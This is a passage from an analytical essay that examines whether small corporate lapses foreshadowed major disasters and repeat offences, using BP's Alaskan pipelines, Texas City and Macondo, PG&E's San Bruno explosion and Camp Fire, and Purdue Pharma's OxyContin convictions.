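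Emails in the files of the Alaska Legislature show how the budget affected BP's corrosion team. In January 2001 its manager, Richard Woollam, asked whether the team could run smart pigs through the transit lines. A colleague replied that it could, with considerable work, and that he thought the western line had "continued to degrade very slowly". That May, managers put some smart pigging elsewhere in the field on hold. In October Woollam cut the use of corrosion inhibitor to meet his budget. In 2002 his team estimated that using 10% less inhibitor would make some pipes corrode about 30% faster.

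BP's senior managers reversed Woollam's most worrying reduction within days and told him to keep looking for other savings. Other companies also held back money. By early 2003 ConocoPhillips had rejected a $2.5 million plan for permanent pigging equipment, some of it for transit lines, and ExxonMobil wanted to see a wider strategy before approving the spending. BP's staff then discussed a smaller engineering project that would cost $1 million.

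The emails that attracted the most attention are weaker evidence, though they do show cost pressure on the corrosion team. *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell* (2007) quotes BP staff who were stopping a corrosion inhibitor for budget reasons, even though they expected more corrosion. But they were discussing pipes that carry water separated from the oil, and the leaks were in the oil transit lines, so the emails do not explain the spills.

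BP's main defence was that it had been spending more. Malone testified that its Alaskan corrosion budget for 2006 was $74 million, 80% higher than in 2001. Starting from 2001 makes the increase look a little larger, because the corrosion team's preliminary budget for Prudhoe Bay that year was about 6% lower than in 2000. Still, the increase was large, and it came while the field was producing less oil.

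BP also hired the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton to investigate. Loy (2007), in *Savings undercut pipeline upkeep*, reported their finding that the corrosion team had made trade-offs to meet its budget. The consultants saw no sign that anyone had acted in bad faith. They also found that larger budgets alone would not have prevented the leaks, because the team regarded the transit lines as safe. The lines had not failed in 29 years, and the processed oil they carried supposedly contained no corrosive water. Baker and colleagues had warned about this sort of confidence in the refineries, where "people can forget to be afraid" after years without an accident.

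CBS News' *BP Pleads Guilty To Environmental Crime* reported prosecutors' estimate that BP had saved $9 million over several years by not regularly cleaning and inspecting the two lines. That was about 0.04% of the company's profit for 2006, but it was a more serious expense for a corrosion team with an annual budget of around $44 million. A company can therefore have ample money for safety while the people who decide on safety spending are short of it.

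Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, compared the two disasters for Congress in May 2007. Snow (2007), in *US House cites similar problems with BP pipeline, refinery*, reported her view that nearly all of Booz Allen's seven root causes had "strong echoes in Texas City", including budget pressure and high management turnover. The overlap supports a shared cause, since different investigators had examined different parts of BP. But causes this broad would fit many large companies, and a subcommittee had asked her to make the comparison. Malone agreed that cost pressure had contributed at both sites, but he thought misplaced confidence in the inhibitor mattered more in Alaska.

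### The guilty pleas of 2007

On 25 October 2007 BP agreed to settle both cases. One subsidiary would plead guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act for Texas City and pay a $50 million fine, the largest ever under that law. BP admitted that since 1999 several procedures required for safe operation had not existed or not been used. The Alaskan subsidiary would plead guilty to a misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act and pay $20 million in fines, restitution and community payments. Both subsidiaries also accepted three years' probation. The Department of Justice's *Prosecution of Environmental Crimes by the Environment and Natural Resources Division* (2007) estimated that the work required at Texas City as a condition of probation would cost BP another $265 million.

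On the same day, BP agreed to pay about $303 million because its traders had cornered the propane market. That was more than four times its combined fines and restitution for the explosion and the spill. A cynical manager could have concluded that safety offences were relatively cheap, but BP also replaced 16 miles of transit line for more than $150 million and planned to spend nearly four times as much on major maintenance at Prudhoe Bay in 2007 as it had in 2004. The Alaskan subsidiary was still on probation when the Macondo well blew out.

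### The Macondo well

BP was drilling the Macondo well in about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean owned the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and supplied most of the crew, while Halliburton cemented the well. On 20 April 2010 the crew was preparing to plug the well and leave, so that another rig could come later to produce the oil. The cement at the bottom failed to hold back oil and gas, which rushed up to the rig and exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

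By that day the well was nearly six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, according to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the spill. The rig and its services cost BP about $1 million a day, or around $40,000 an hour. The table lists the main disputed decisions, with figures from a letter that Representatives Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak, who led a House investigation, sent to BP in June 2010.

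| Decision | Saving |
|---|---|
| Line the well with one continuous steel casing, which leaves fewer barriers to gas than a shorter liner | $7 million to $10 million |
| Use six centralisers, which hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement surrounds it evenly, when Halliburton had recommended 21 | About 10 hours |
| Circulate the drilling mud only briefly before cementing | Up to 12 hours |
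| Send home the contractors who had come to check the cement | 9 to 12 hours and about $118,000 |
| Pump the cement without waiting for proof that the mixture was stable | Some time |
| Accept a pressure test with unexplained readings | Some time |
| Replace heavy mud with seawater before setting a second cement plug | Unclear |

The pressure test was the last good chance to prevent the blowout. The crew lowered the pressure in the well to see whether anything would flow in. Pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero, which meant the cement was leaking. A second pipe showed no pressure. The crew and BP's supervisors could have done more testing in a few hours at most, but they accepted an explanation for the difference that the commission's experts later rejected.

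Some of the other decisions may have made no difference. The oil and gas probably came up inside the casing, so the choice of casing may not have mattered. After the blowout, Halliburton ran simulations that showed little difference between six centralisers and 21, and it later pleaded guilty to destroying the results. The manager who objected to the extra centralisers complained about the ten hours, but he also mistakenly believed they were the wrong type and might come loose in the well.

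In November 2010 the commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said that he had not yet seen a case of someone consciously choosing money over safety. The next day the commission's co-chairs responded by criticising the safety culture on the rig and the rush to finish the well. In its final report the commission listed nine decisions that had increased the risk, and judged that seven of them had saved time, "whether purposeful or not". It accepted the use of quicker methods that were equally safe, but criticised BP's Macondo team for having no formal system to check that they were.

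Bartlit and the commission could both be right. A team that is six weeks late may find reasons to believe a quick option is safe, so cost pressure can influence its decision without anyone seeing a choice between money and safety. But in 2014 a federal judge took a harsher view, finding BP grossly negligent and describing some of its decisions as driven by profit.

#### Was there a link to the earlier disasters?

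The missing check is the best candidate for a shared cause, since BP had also cut budgets and staff at Texas City without reviewing how this would affect process safety. BP and Transocean also still gave a lot of weight to injury figures. On the day of the blowout, executives from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day's work. There was some continuity in management too, as Tony Hayward ran BP's exploration and production division when the Alaskan lines leaked and was chief executive by the time of Macondo.

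However, BP's history cannot explain other companies' mistakes. Halliburton had test results from February 2010 suggesting that its cement mixture was unstable. Transocean's crew missed signs for most of an hour that oil and gas were entering the well. The judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. The commission concluded that the root causes were systemic, and that without reform a similar disaster might well happen again.

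Transocean had also experienced a similar near miss in December 2009. One of its crews in the North Sea was replacing mud with seawater after a successful pressure test when oil and gas entered the well, but the crew managed to shut the well in. Transocean prepared a warning about the incident, but the warning did not reach the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

### Whether Texas City was a lapse at all

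The Texas City explosion killed 15 people, so it was a costly failure rather than a small lapse. It had its own earlier lapses, including the unrepaired gauges and the eight earlier releases from the stack. If Texas City was a warning of Macondo, it supports a different claim, that a company that has had one disaster is more likely to have another. That may be true, but it is much less useful because the warning comes only after people have died. The Prudhoe Bay spill killed nobody, but it was also too large to count as a small lapse.

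A better example is BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland, where three incidents in 2000 caused no serious injuries. The UK's Health and Safety Executive reported in 2003 that BP lacked a strong and consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. It recommended measuring process safety separately, because injury figures were an unreliable guide to the risk of a major accident. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP had told its refineries about these lessons but had not made sure they acted on them. So before the explosion at Texas City, a regulator had publicly identified one of its main causes by studying smaller incidents at another site. The Grangemouth report gave readers good reason to worry about BP's other refineries, but much less reason to worry about its wells.

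## Unreliable safety records: PG&E, San Bruno and the Camp Fire

At Texas City, a faulty gauge misled BP's operators about the level of liquid in a tower. Inaccurate safety records can mislead a company's staff in the same way, and for decades. Engineers can't see a buried pipeline, so they depend on files that describe the pipe, its tests and its past faults. A wrong entry looks like a clerical lapse and does no visible harm, but it can lead even careful engineers who follow every procedure to set the wrong pressure or choose the wrong inspection.

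Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. In September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people. In November 2018 one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85.

### The pipe at San Bruno

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) is the fullest summary of the explosion. Line 132, a 30-inch pipeline, burst in a residential area at about 6:11 p.m. The blast left a crater 72 feet long and threw a 3,000-pound piece of pipe 100 feet. The fire destroyed 38 homes, and PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

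The fault dated from 1956, when PG&E moved part of the line and installed a badly made section. One of its lengthwise seams was only partly welded, which anyone looking at the pipe could have seen. The flaw grew for 54 years. On the day of the explosion, poorly planned electrical work at a terminal in Milpitas raised the pressure, and the seam ruptured.

PG&E's records listed the pipe as seamless. The company acknowledged the mistake in April 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Error in Pacific Gas & Electric records didn’t affect inspection* (2011). An error like this can undermine a safety programme in four steps:

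1. The database lists a seamless pipe, so engineers see no seam to worry about.
2. The company uses the database to rank the threats to each pipe. PG&E's ranking understated the danger from manufacturing faults and overstated the danger from other people's digging.
3. The company chooses an inspection method to suit the threats it ranked highest. PG&E's method for Line 132 could not detect a faulty seam.
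4. The inspection finds no faulty seam, so nobody has a reason to correct the database.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to PG&E's president, gives the details of the company's ranking and inspection. The records' effect on the pressure limit is less certain. Testing the pipe with water at well above normal pressure would probably have exposed the weld, whatever the database listed. But federal and state rules exempted older pipelines from such tests and let operators rely on the pressures a pipe had carried in the past.

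PG&E denied that its records had contributed to the accident, and the denial is somewhat plausible, because the NTSB found that the company had also disregarded faults it knew about. Line 132 had cracked seams dating from its construction in 1948, and at least one seam had leaked. PG&E ignored those faults, so it might have ignored a correct entry in its records too.

### What was on record before 2010

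The NTSB connected San Bruno with two earlier accidents. In 1981 a punctured PG&E pipeline leaked in San Francisco, and the company's problems included inaccurate records and responders who could not close the valves. On Christmas Eve 2008, there was a fatal gas explosion in Rancho Cordova, near Sacramento. PG&E had installed a piece of pipe that was never meant for use, and the first person it sent to the emergency was unqualified to handle it. The NTSB concluded that the recurring deficiencies showed a "systemic problem". The Rancho Cordova explosion was too serious to count as a small lapse, but it was a warning about the quality of PG&E's pipes less than two years before San Bruno.

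A lesser-known lapse fits the definition better. In 2005 auditors from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates PG&E, found that the company had not considered installing valves that close automatically or by remote control. Federal rules required PG&E to weigh several factors when deciding whether to install them, such as how quickly it could detect a leak. In a 2006 memorandum responding to the auditors, PG&E did not directly discuss any of these factors, but concluded that the valves would have "little or no effect on increasing human safety".

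At San Bruno, two mechanics who had reported for work on their own initiative closed the nearest valves by hand. PG&E's manager of gas system operations later acknowledged that remote valves could have saved about an hour. The lack of remote valves did not cause the explosion, but this lapse was on record five years earlier, looked minor and made the fire worse. Cost is one of the usual objections to such valves, and the rules let the operator decide whether to install them.

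The full extent of the records problem emerged only after the explosion. In a draft ruling for the state commission, *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Regarding Allegations of Violations*, Yip-Kikugawa (2015) found 33 violations, mostly involving gas records. Counted separately, the violations lasted a total of 350,189 days, or about 29 years each on average. PG&E (2012) argued in its defence that federal and state auditors had not identified the faults in its data before September 2010. Someone judging the company in 2009 could have known about the inaccurate records of 1981 and the audit of 2005, but not about most of these violations.

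Auditors working for the state also found that PG&E had spent some of its gas-safety money on other things, which is evidence of cost pressure. That makes neglect more likely, but it does not show that a larger budget would have led anyone to correct an entry about a pipe from 1956.

### Punishment, and more false records

In April 2015 the state commission voted unanimously for a $1.6 billion penalty (Troutman Pepper Locke, *PG&E Fined A Record $1.6 Billion By California PUC*, 2015). More than half, $850 million, was for safety work on gas pipelines (Violation Tracker). Another $400 million went to customers as a credit on their bills, and $300 million went to the state as a fine. A federal court convicted PG&E of six felonies in 2016 and put it on five years' probation from January 2017 (Dalton, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*, 2022).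 These penalties were substantial, but nearly all of them concerned gas. PG&E had defined the problem just as narrowly in its *Submission of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2011), where it conceded that its gas transmission business needed a sharper focus on public safety.

Even the gas records remained unreliable. Utilities mark the position of their buried pipes before anyone digs nearby, and *Utility fined $25.6 million for recordkeeping violations* reports that regulators fined PG&E that amount for relying on inaccurate records for this work. In December 2018, while the company was on probation, the state commission made a more serious allegation, that staff had falsified records for years after San Bruno so that late marking jobs appeared to be on time. Unlike a missing file from 1956, which may be an inherited problem, these records were new and the alleged errors were deliberate.

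### The hook that started the Camp Fire

The Caribou-Palermo power line had been in service since 1921, and PG&E had owned it since 1930. Its cables hung from steel hooks that passed through holes in metal plates on the towers. Over the decades the hooks and plates wore each other away. On the morning of 8 November 2018 a hook snapped, and a live cable swung against the steel tower. The resulting arc started the Camp Fire, as KQED (2019) describes. The fire destroyed 18,804 buildings, according to UPI (2019), and nearly wiped out the town of Paradise.

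PG&E's crews had not climbed the tower since at least 2001. State investigators found that this violated PG&E's policy of doing climbing inspections on towers with recurring problems, and that a climb could have revealed the worn hook (Los Angeles Times, 2019). PG&E had inspected the tower from the ground in 2014. But its inspectors testified that they could not have seen this kind of wear without climbing, prosecutors told ABC10 (*PG&E knew old power line parts had 'severe wear'*).

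PG&E's files could not make up for the missing inspections either. The company could not say whether the hook was the original. It had received worrying information about such hooks more than 30 years before the fire, and KQED reported that PG&E could not say what it had done in response.

The best evidence of how missing records affected PG&E's power lines comes from a different line, near San Francisco Bay. About seven months before the Camp Fire, a crew there found badly worn plates of the type that hold the hooks. PG&E's manual required immediate repairs once a part was half worn through, and one plate was 62% worn. The company's laboratory nevertheless calculated that the plates would last another 25 to 28 years.

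The laboratory divided the plates' wear by their age to get a yearly rate, then worked out how long the remaining metal would last. But it had no record of their age, so it assumed that PG&E had installed them in 1946. If the plates were really half that old, they had worn twice as fast, and 28 years of remaining life would become 14. The calculation also assumed that the plates would never crack, but the Camp Fire hook broke by cracking.

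The laboratory recommended more inspections in a report it finished on 20 June 2018. Six days later, PG&E ordered crews to climb every tower on the Caribou-Palermo line. The crews had not reached the tower with the broken hook by November. PG&E did not tell ABC10 whether the order was a response to the report. If it was, the company recognised the warning but did not act on it fast enough.

#### The cost of looking

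*Can Pacific Gas and Electric operate without starting wildfires?* (Brekke, 2022) reports that the broken hook fits in the palm of a hand. Replacing it would have cost almost nothing compared with the fire, but PG&E did not know which hook would break, and finding out would have meant sending crews up a great many towers. A fair comparison would therefore set the cost of the fire against the cost of a whole inspection programme.

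PG&E had been cutting that programme. Prosecutors found that PG&E workers had once climbed towers on a regular schedule but later did so only when something prompted a closer look. The company also listed supervisors in red if they were over their inspection budgets and in green if they were under, and adjusted their bonuses accordingly. PG&E admitted this to a federal judge and said it had stopped. It denied having a policy of running parts until they failed, though a former PG&E engineer told ABC10 that colleagues had talked about one. In 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

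The evidence of cost pressure is clearer here than for San Bruno, because the bonuses rewarded supervisors for spending less on the work that could have found the hook.

### Did the gas and power failures share a cause?

Catherine Sandoval, a former state utilities commissioner, told ABC10 that PG&E's disasters all involved poor management of life-and-death information. Later fires support her view. In 2020, a tree started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. Crews may have marked that tree for removal before the fire, but nobody followed up. PG&E had rated the line that started the Dixie Fire of 2021 among its riskiest, yet Sandoval told Brekke that the operators who could have cut the power apparently did not know this. The company also had to ask its tree-clearing contractors for records it did not hold.

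The hook is a weaker example. A perfect record of its age would have given PG&E a good reason to inspect it, but would not have shown how worn it was. Someone had to climb the tower to see the wear, and PG&E's own policy already required that. Even if PG&E had corrected all its gas records in 2011, the hook would still have been there in 2018. The gas and electricity divisions employed different people, and PG&E changed its chief executive more than once between the disasters.

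Budget pressure is more plausible than bad records as a shared cause of San Bruno and the Camp Fire. PG&E spent gas-safety money elsewhere, and it rewarded supervisors in the electricity division for cheap inspections. But there is no evidence that the same managers or budget process lay behind both.

Another possibility is that PG&E was too reluctant to interrupt supply. More than an hour after the San Bruno explosion, a supervisor asked the gas control room whether it could close some valves remotely. An operator replied that they would rather lose as few customers as possible and have mechanics close the valves by hand. Two minutes later another supervisor asked, and the operator closed the valves. William Alsup, the federal judge who oversaw PG&E's probation, thought the electricity division had a "deep-rooted obsession for keeping power flowing". But one remark in an emergency is weak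 evidence, and any utility wants to keep its customers supplied.

#### Drought, housing and the regulator

PG&E has pointed to heat, drought and record winds. Alsup replied that these made the fires worse but did not start them, and that they were reasons for the company to take more care. He was right about blame, but the weather still matters for predicting how much harm a lapse will do. A hook that broke in a wet January might have caused only a power cut. Leaving worn hooks in place may therefore have been a small lapse for most of the line's life and become a deadly one as the hills dried out, without PG&E's behaviour getting any worse.

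More homes in areas prone to fire similarly mean more deaths when a fire starts, but they don't explain why a hook breaks. PG&E estimates that about half of its territory lies in districts with a high fire threat.

Poor regulation is a more serious rival explanation, because the state commission oversaw both divisions and approved the prices that paid for their work. The NTSB blamed the commission for missing the weaknesses in PG&E's pipeline programme, and its chairman, Deborah Hersman, accused regulators of "blind trust" in the companies they oversaw, as ISHN reported. But low prices can't be the whole explanation if PG&E was spending safety money on other things. Lax oversight would also have affected California's other utilities, so if PG&E did worse than they did, oversight can't explain the difference.

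In 2017, someone who knew only about San Bruno had good reason to distrust PG&E's data in general, and to ask its electricity division how old its equipment was and when workers had last climbed each tower. They could not have predicted from San Bruno that a hook would break near Paradise, but the answers to those questions would have revealed the danger.

### Probation and after

Alsup used PG&E's probation for the gas explosion to press it about wildfires. After the company's lines started 17 fires in October 2017, he proposed requiring it to switch off lines threatened by uncleared trees whenever a windstorm was coming. PG&E objected that its customers depended on electricity, and he did not impose the condition. The company later adopted a similar programme voluntarily. In the programme's first year, 2019, PG&E's local distribution lines started no fires during the windstorms, although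 one of its high-voltage transmission lines started the Kincade Fire. Customers complained about the power cuts, PG&E relaxed its criteria for them, and the Zogg Fire followed. Alsup did require PG&E to hire and train at least 30 tree inspectors of its own, and he later regretted not requiring more.

More inspection was not always enough. After the Camp Fire, a consultant for the victims photographed worn hooks on another PG&E line, and NBC Bay Area reported that Alsup suspected the company's inspectors had missed the wear.

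Alsup gave his closing assessment in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E’s Probation* (2022). By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, killing 113 people. He wrote, "I must acknowledge failure", and called the company "a continuing menace to California". He blamed its reliance on contractors to clear trees and its reluctance to cut power. In the Dixie Fire, PG&E left a line switched on for hours while a fallen tree heated up against it. The line served only three customers, of which two had already lost power and the third, a railway, had batteries.

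Alsup had studied PG&E for five years, so his view deserves considerable weight. But his count of fires does not separate the effects of the company's conduct from those of the unusually dry conditions, and most of the deaths were in the Camp Fire, which had nothing to do with trees. He also credited PG&E with real improvements, including settings that cut power faster when something disturbs a line. He thought these settings would have prevented the Dixie Fire.

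PG&E described itself in early 2022 as a "fundamentally safer company". It had promised to bury 10,000 miles of power lines, which Brekke, using the company's long-quoted estimates, said could cost up to $30 billion. The state also gave it a safety certificate, despite shortcomings that Dalton describes. The Edgewood Fire followed that June, a few months after PG&E's probation ended, and staff of the California Public Utilities Commission found that the company had broken several rules for overhead lines. In September the Mosquito Fire burned 76,788 acres and destroyed 78 structures but killed nobody. The commission's *Incident Investigation Report* (2025) on PG&E's part in that fire is dated July 2025, almost three years later, so even careful outsiders are slow to learn about the company's lapses.

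## Repeating an offence after being punished: Purdue Pharma

In 2007 a company in the Purdue group pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the painkiller OxyContin. In 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to crimes that had helped it sell more OxyContin and other opioids. Both convictions involved the same drug, whereas PG&E was on probation for an explosion in its gas business when a power line in its electricity business started the Camp Fire.

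When a company commits an offence similar to one it has already been punished for, this is stronger evidence about the company than an unpunished lapse, because it rules out some innocent explanations. Managers may not know about an unpunished lapse by their staff, or may have misread the rule. After a conviction, they have had notice, have paid a penalty, and often have a duty to report new violations. If the offence recurs anyway, its cause was probably strong enough to persist despite the punishment.

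Evidence from repeat offences has two drawbacks. Investigators watch convicted companies more closely, so they may find offences that would go unnoticed elsewhere. The evidence also arrives late, since anyone making a forecast before the second offence can use only the first conviction.

### What Purdue admitted in 2007

OxyContin is a tablet that releases an opioid, oxycodone, slowly enough for patients to take it every 12 hours. The company described its offence, misbranding the drug, in the *Agreed Statement of Facts*, part of its plea agreement in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia. Under US law, a drug is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any respect. Labelling includes the brochures and article reprints that sales representatives hand to doctors. Misbranding is a felony if it is intended to defraud or mislead.

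Purdue had no clinical study showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less prone to abuse than other painkillers. In 1995, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim". But from December 1995 to June 2001, some Purdue supervisors and employees promoted the drug as less addictive, less prone to abuse and less likely to cause withdrawal. Some told doctors that it gave no "buzz" and could help them "weed out" addicts.

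In 2000 Purdue gave its sales force an article on a study of osteoarthritis patients, which indicated that people on low doses could stop taking OxyContin abruptly without withdrawal symptoms. In February 2001 a review identified 11 patients in the study with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked whether to write up the finding or whether it would "add to the current negative press", and a supervisor advised against writing it up. Between the review and the end of June, Purdue gave its representatives another 10,615 copies of the article.

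The FDA was also partly responsible. It approved a package insert stating that OxyContin's slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", and Purdue's representatives then exaggerated the claim.

On 10 May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding and agreed to pay $600 million. Jones, the presiding judge, accepted the plea that July, and his *Opinion and Order* itemised the payment. The largest items were a forfeiture of $276.1 million, $160 million for government health programmes and $130 million for private claims. The criminal fine was only $500,000, the legal maximum.

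Three executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and agreed to pay another $34.5 million between them. They were Michael Friedman, the president, Howard Udell, the chief lawyer, and Paul Goldenheim, the former chief scientific officer. The law allows a court to convict executives who had the authority to prevent or correct misbranding, even if they did not know about it. Jones thought prison was a close question but decided against it because prosecutors had not proved that the men knew about the misbranding. The prosecutors expected the convictions to deter the whole industry.

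### The integrity agreement

Purdue Pharma also signed a five-year agreement with the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Companies accept such agreements so that the inspector general will not try to exclude them from Medicare, Medicaid and other public health programmes, as the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreements* explains. Exclusion would be disastrous for most drug makers.

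The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with Purdue required the company to keep a compliance officer who reported to the board and did not answer to the chief lawyer. Outside reviewers had to examine Purdue's promotional work every year, and its managers had to spend five full days a year watching each sales representative with doctors. Purdue also needed policies to keep its payments to doctors lawful and to stop bonuses from encouraging improper sales. It had to report any probable violation within 30 days of determining that one had occurred.

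This was a demanding list, but Purdue's own staff decided whether there was anything to report. The fixed penalties were also tiny, at $1,000 to $2,500 a day for most breaches and $5,000 for each false certification. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm admits deceit about painkiller* put OxyContin's 2004 sales at $1.3 billion, or roughly $2,500 a minute. The threat of exclusion must have mattered far more than these penalties.

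The duty to report covered the laws on public health programmes and the FDA's rules on labelling and promotion. It did not cover Purdue's duties to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which regulates the supply of opioids. The most serious charge in 2020 centred on those duties.

### The pleas of 2020

The DEA limits annual production of drugs like oxycodone based on an estimate of legitimate need. Manufacturers must also guard against diversion, the movement of drugs from medical use to the black market.

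Since 2002, Purdue had run a programme to detect diversion. Sales representatives reported warning signs, such as long queues outside a surgery or patients who had travelled a long way. Senior staff then decided whether representatives should stop visiting the doctor. If so, they put the doctor on a list known as "Region Zero".

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2020), the company admitted three conspiracies:

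1. **Deceiving the DEA, from May 2007 to March 2017.** Purdue had enough information to stop visiting more than 100 doctors and other prescribers and to report them to the DEA, but it did not do so. It also sent the DEA sales figures to support its requests for production quotas without disclosing that Region Zero prescribers had written over 1.4 million of the OxyContin prescriptions. Purdue was therefore presenting prescriptions as legitimate demand even when it distrusted the prescribers too much to visit them.
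2. **Paying doctors, from June 2009 to March 2017.** Purdue gave two doctors speaking fees and other payments, partly to induce them to prescribe more of its opioids.
3. **Paying for software alerts, in 2016.** Practice Fusion supplied doctors with free software for patient records. It offered to add alerts prompting them to assess patients' pain and document a treatment plan, and told Purdue that this could increase prescriptions of its slow-release opioids. A Purdue marketing employee listed such growth as the objective and estimated the return on the investment. Purdue paid $959,700.

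The first charge also covered helping prescribers dispense drugs without a legitimate medical purpose. Purdue, by then bankrupt, entered its pleas on 24 November 2020.

| Part of the federal settlement | Nominal sum | How it was to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $3.544 billion | An unsecured claim in the bankruptcy |
| Forfeiture | $2 billion | $225 million in cash, with credit of up to $1.775 billion for value passed to state, local and tribal governments |
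| Civil settlement | $2.8 billion | An unsecured claim in the bankruptcy |

Mulvihill (2026) reported in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* that the federal government agreed to collect $225 million of about $8.3 billion, or less than 3%. This was less lenient than it looks, because a bankrupt company can pay out only a limited amount and the money that prosecutors gave up could go to other creditors. Prosecutors agreed to these terms after the crimes had ended, so the small payment can't help explain why Purdue committed the crimes.

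The two guilty pleas came from different companies, Purdue Frederick first and then Purdue Pharma. *Big Pharma Commits Crime, Doesn't Do Time* (Common Dreams, 2007) reports that a spokesman, asked about the difference, called them "independent, associated companies" and did not explain the choice of company. Anyone counting convictions by company name would therefore find two first offenders. But in 2020 prosecutors and Purdue agreed to apply the part of the federal sentencing guidelines that increases a fine for a history of similar misconduct.

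### Did Purdue reoffend, or never stop?

Purdue admitted deceiving the DEA starting in May 2007, the month of the first guilty plea. That date probably reflects the scope of the prosecution rather than when the deception began. The 2020 agreement covers conduct from May 2007 onwards, presumably because the first case had dealt with earlier conduct. Purdue's diversion programme was already five years old by then, and its faults may have been just as old.

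If so, Purdue was already breaking the law when it was punished in 2007, and it carried on afterwards. This counts against the idea that its managers learned to break the law from a light penalty. It still reflects badly on Purdue, because the managers had every reason in 2007 to examine how the company sold OxyContin. The payments to doctors are a clearer case of repetition, because they started about two years after the first plea, while Purdue was under an integrity agreement that specifically covered such payments.

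The two sets of offences also differed. In 2007 Purdue admitted to making false claims about its drug, the most recent of which it had made six years earlier. In 2020 it admitted to visiting and paying the wrong doctors and misleading a different agency. A regulator who checked only whether sales representatives had stopped making the old claims could have concluded that the company had reformed.

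### A large first offence and a different kind of pressure

Purdue's first conviction does not fit the argument from small lapses to large failures, because it did not look minor at the time. Like BP's explosion at Texas City, it was a costly failure in its own right. Jones noted that the $600 million was reportedly among the largest sums in the industry's history. John Brownlee, the chief federal prosecutor in the case, said that "scores died as a result of OxyContin abuse", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007).

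A smaller incident began in December 1995, when the FDA questioned a graph in Purdue's launch materials that accompanied a claim of "fewer 'peaks and valleys'" in the blood than with ordinary oxycodone. Purdue replied that it had deleted the claim. In December 1998 a pharmacist whom Purdue had hired to train its district sales managers used a false graph to make a similar claim, and said it meant less potential for abuse. Anyone who knew about both events would have had good reason to distrust the company's promises. But the training was internal, and Purdue had only deleted the earlier claim, not promised never to use the idea again.

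The argument's second premise, that people made the decisive choices under cost pressure, fits Purdue only if cost pressure includes pressure to protect revenue. BP and PG&E saved money by putting off work on equipment, whereas Purdue would have had to give up sales to act safely, by dropping suspicious doctors and disclosing figures that might have reduced its production quota.

This difference affects how much managers are likely to know. An engineer who postpones an inspection may believe that the pipe is sound. Purdue's sales data pointed to the danger, because a doctor who prescribed enormous quantities of opioids was both a warning sign and an excellent customer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations* (2020) describes a doctor whom patients called "the Candyman". The government alleged that Purdue had learned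 of his reputation, yet its representatives met him more than 300 times.

### The owners and the price of a conviction

One explanation for Purdue's repeat offence is that the same people still owned the company and the first penalty was small compared with its sales. This is more specific than saying that the company had a general disposition to break rules.

The Sackler family had owned the business since 1952 and gave up control only shortly before the bankruptcy, according to ABC News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers*. Of the three convicted executives, Goldenheim had left in 2004 and Friedman was no longer president by July 2007. The misconduct continued afterwards, so it probably did not depend on them.

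The government also alleged that five members of the family that owned Purdue knew in 2012 that the legitimate market for the company's opioids had shrunk, but asked executives to recapture the lost sales. It said they then approved a marketing programme, "Evolve to Excellence", which focused on doctors who were already writing 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as their peers. The family agreed to pay $225 million to settle these and other civil claims. No court has ruled on the claims, and prosecutors charged no individuals in the 2020 case.

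The $600 million was less than half of what OxyContin earned in 2004. From 2008 to 2018 Purdue paid the family about $10.7 billion, though the family says nearly half of that went on taxes for the business. These figures fit Admati and colleagues' model, in which owners tolerate misconduct because it earns more than the expected fine, but they don't show that anyone at Purdue made that calculation.

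A company with a general disposition to offend should commit many kinds of offence, but almost everything Purdue admitted in the two cases helped it sell opioids. This favours the explanation based on owners and money, though only modestly, because investigators were looking at opioid sales and were less likely to find offences of other kinds.

Purdue's ownership cannot explain the conduct of the rest of the industry. Other drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacies have also settled opioid claims, in settlements worth more than $50 billion in total. Regulators may have been too weak to restrain any of these companies. At Purdue's sentencing in 2026, Judge Madeline Cox Arleo criticised the federal government for approving OxyContin and missing signs of abuse, and told victims, "Your government failed you" (Fox Business, *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case*, 2026).

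If ownership and incentives explain why Purdue reoffended, the first conviction was a useful warning because neither had changed. An outsider in 2007 could see that Purdue still belonged to the same family, still depended on OxyContin and could afford the penalty. Those facts were enough to justify checking its reports to the DEA independently. Estimating the probability of a second offence would also have required knowing how often convicted companies reoffend.

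### Bankruptcy and the end of Purdue

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court struck down parts of an earlier settlement, and the states negotiated a new one that required the Sacklers to pay more. A bankruptcy judge approved the new plan in November 2025.

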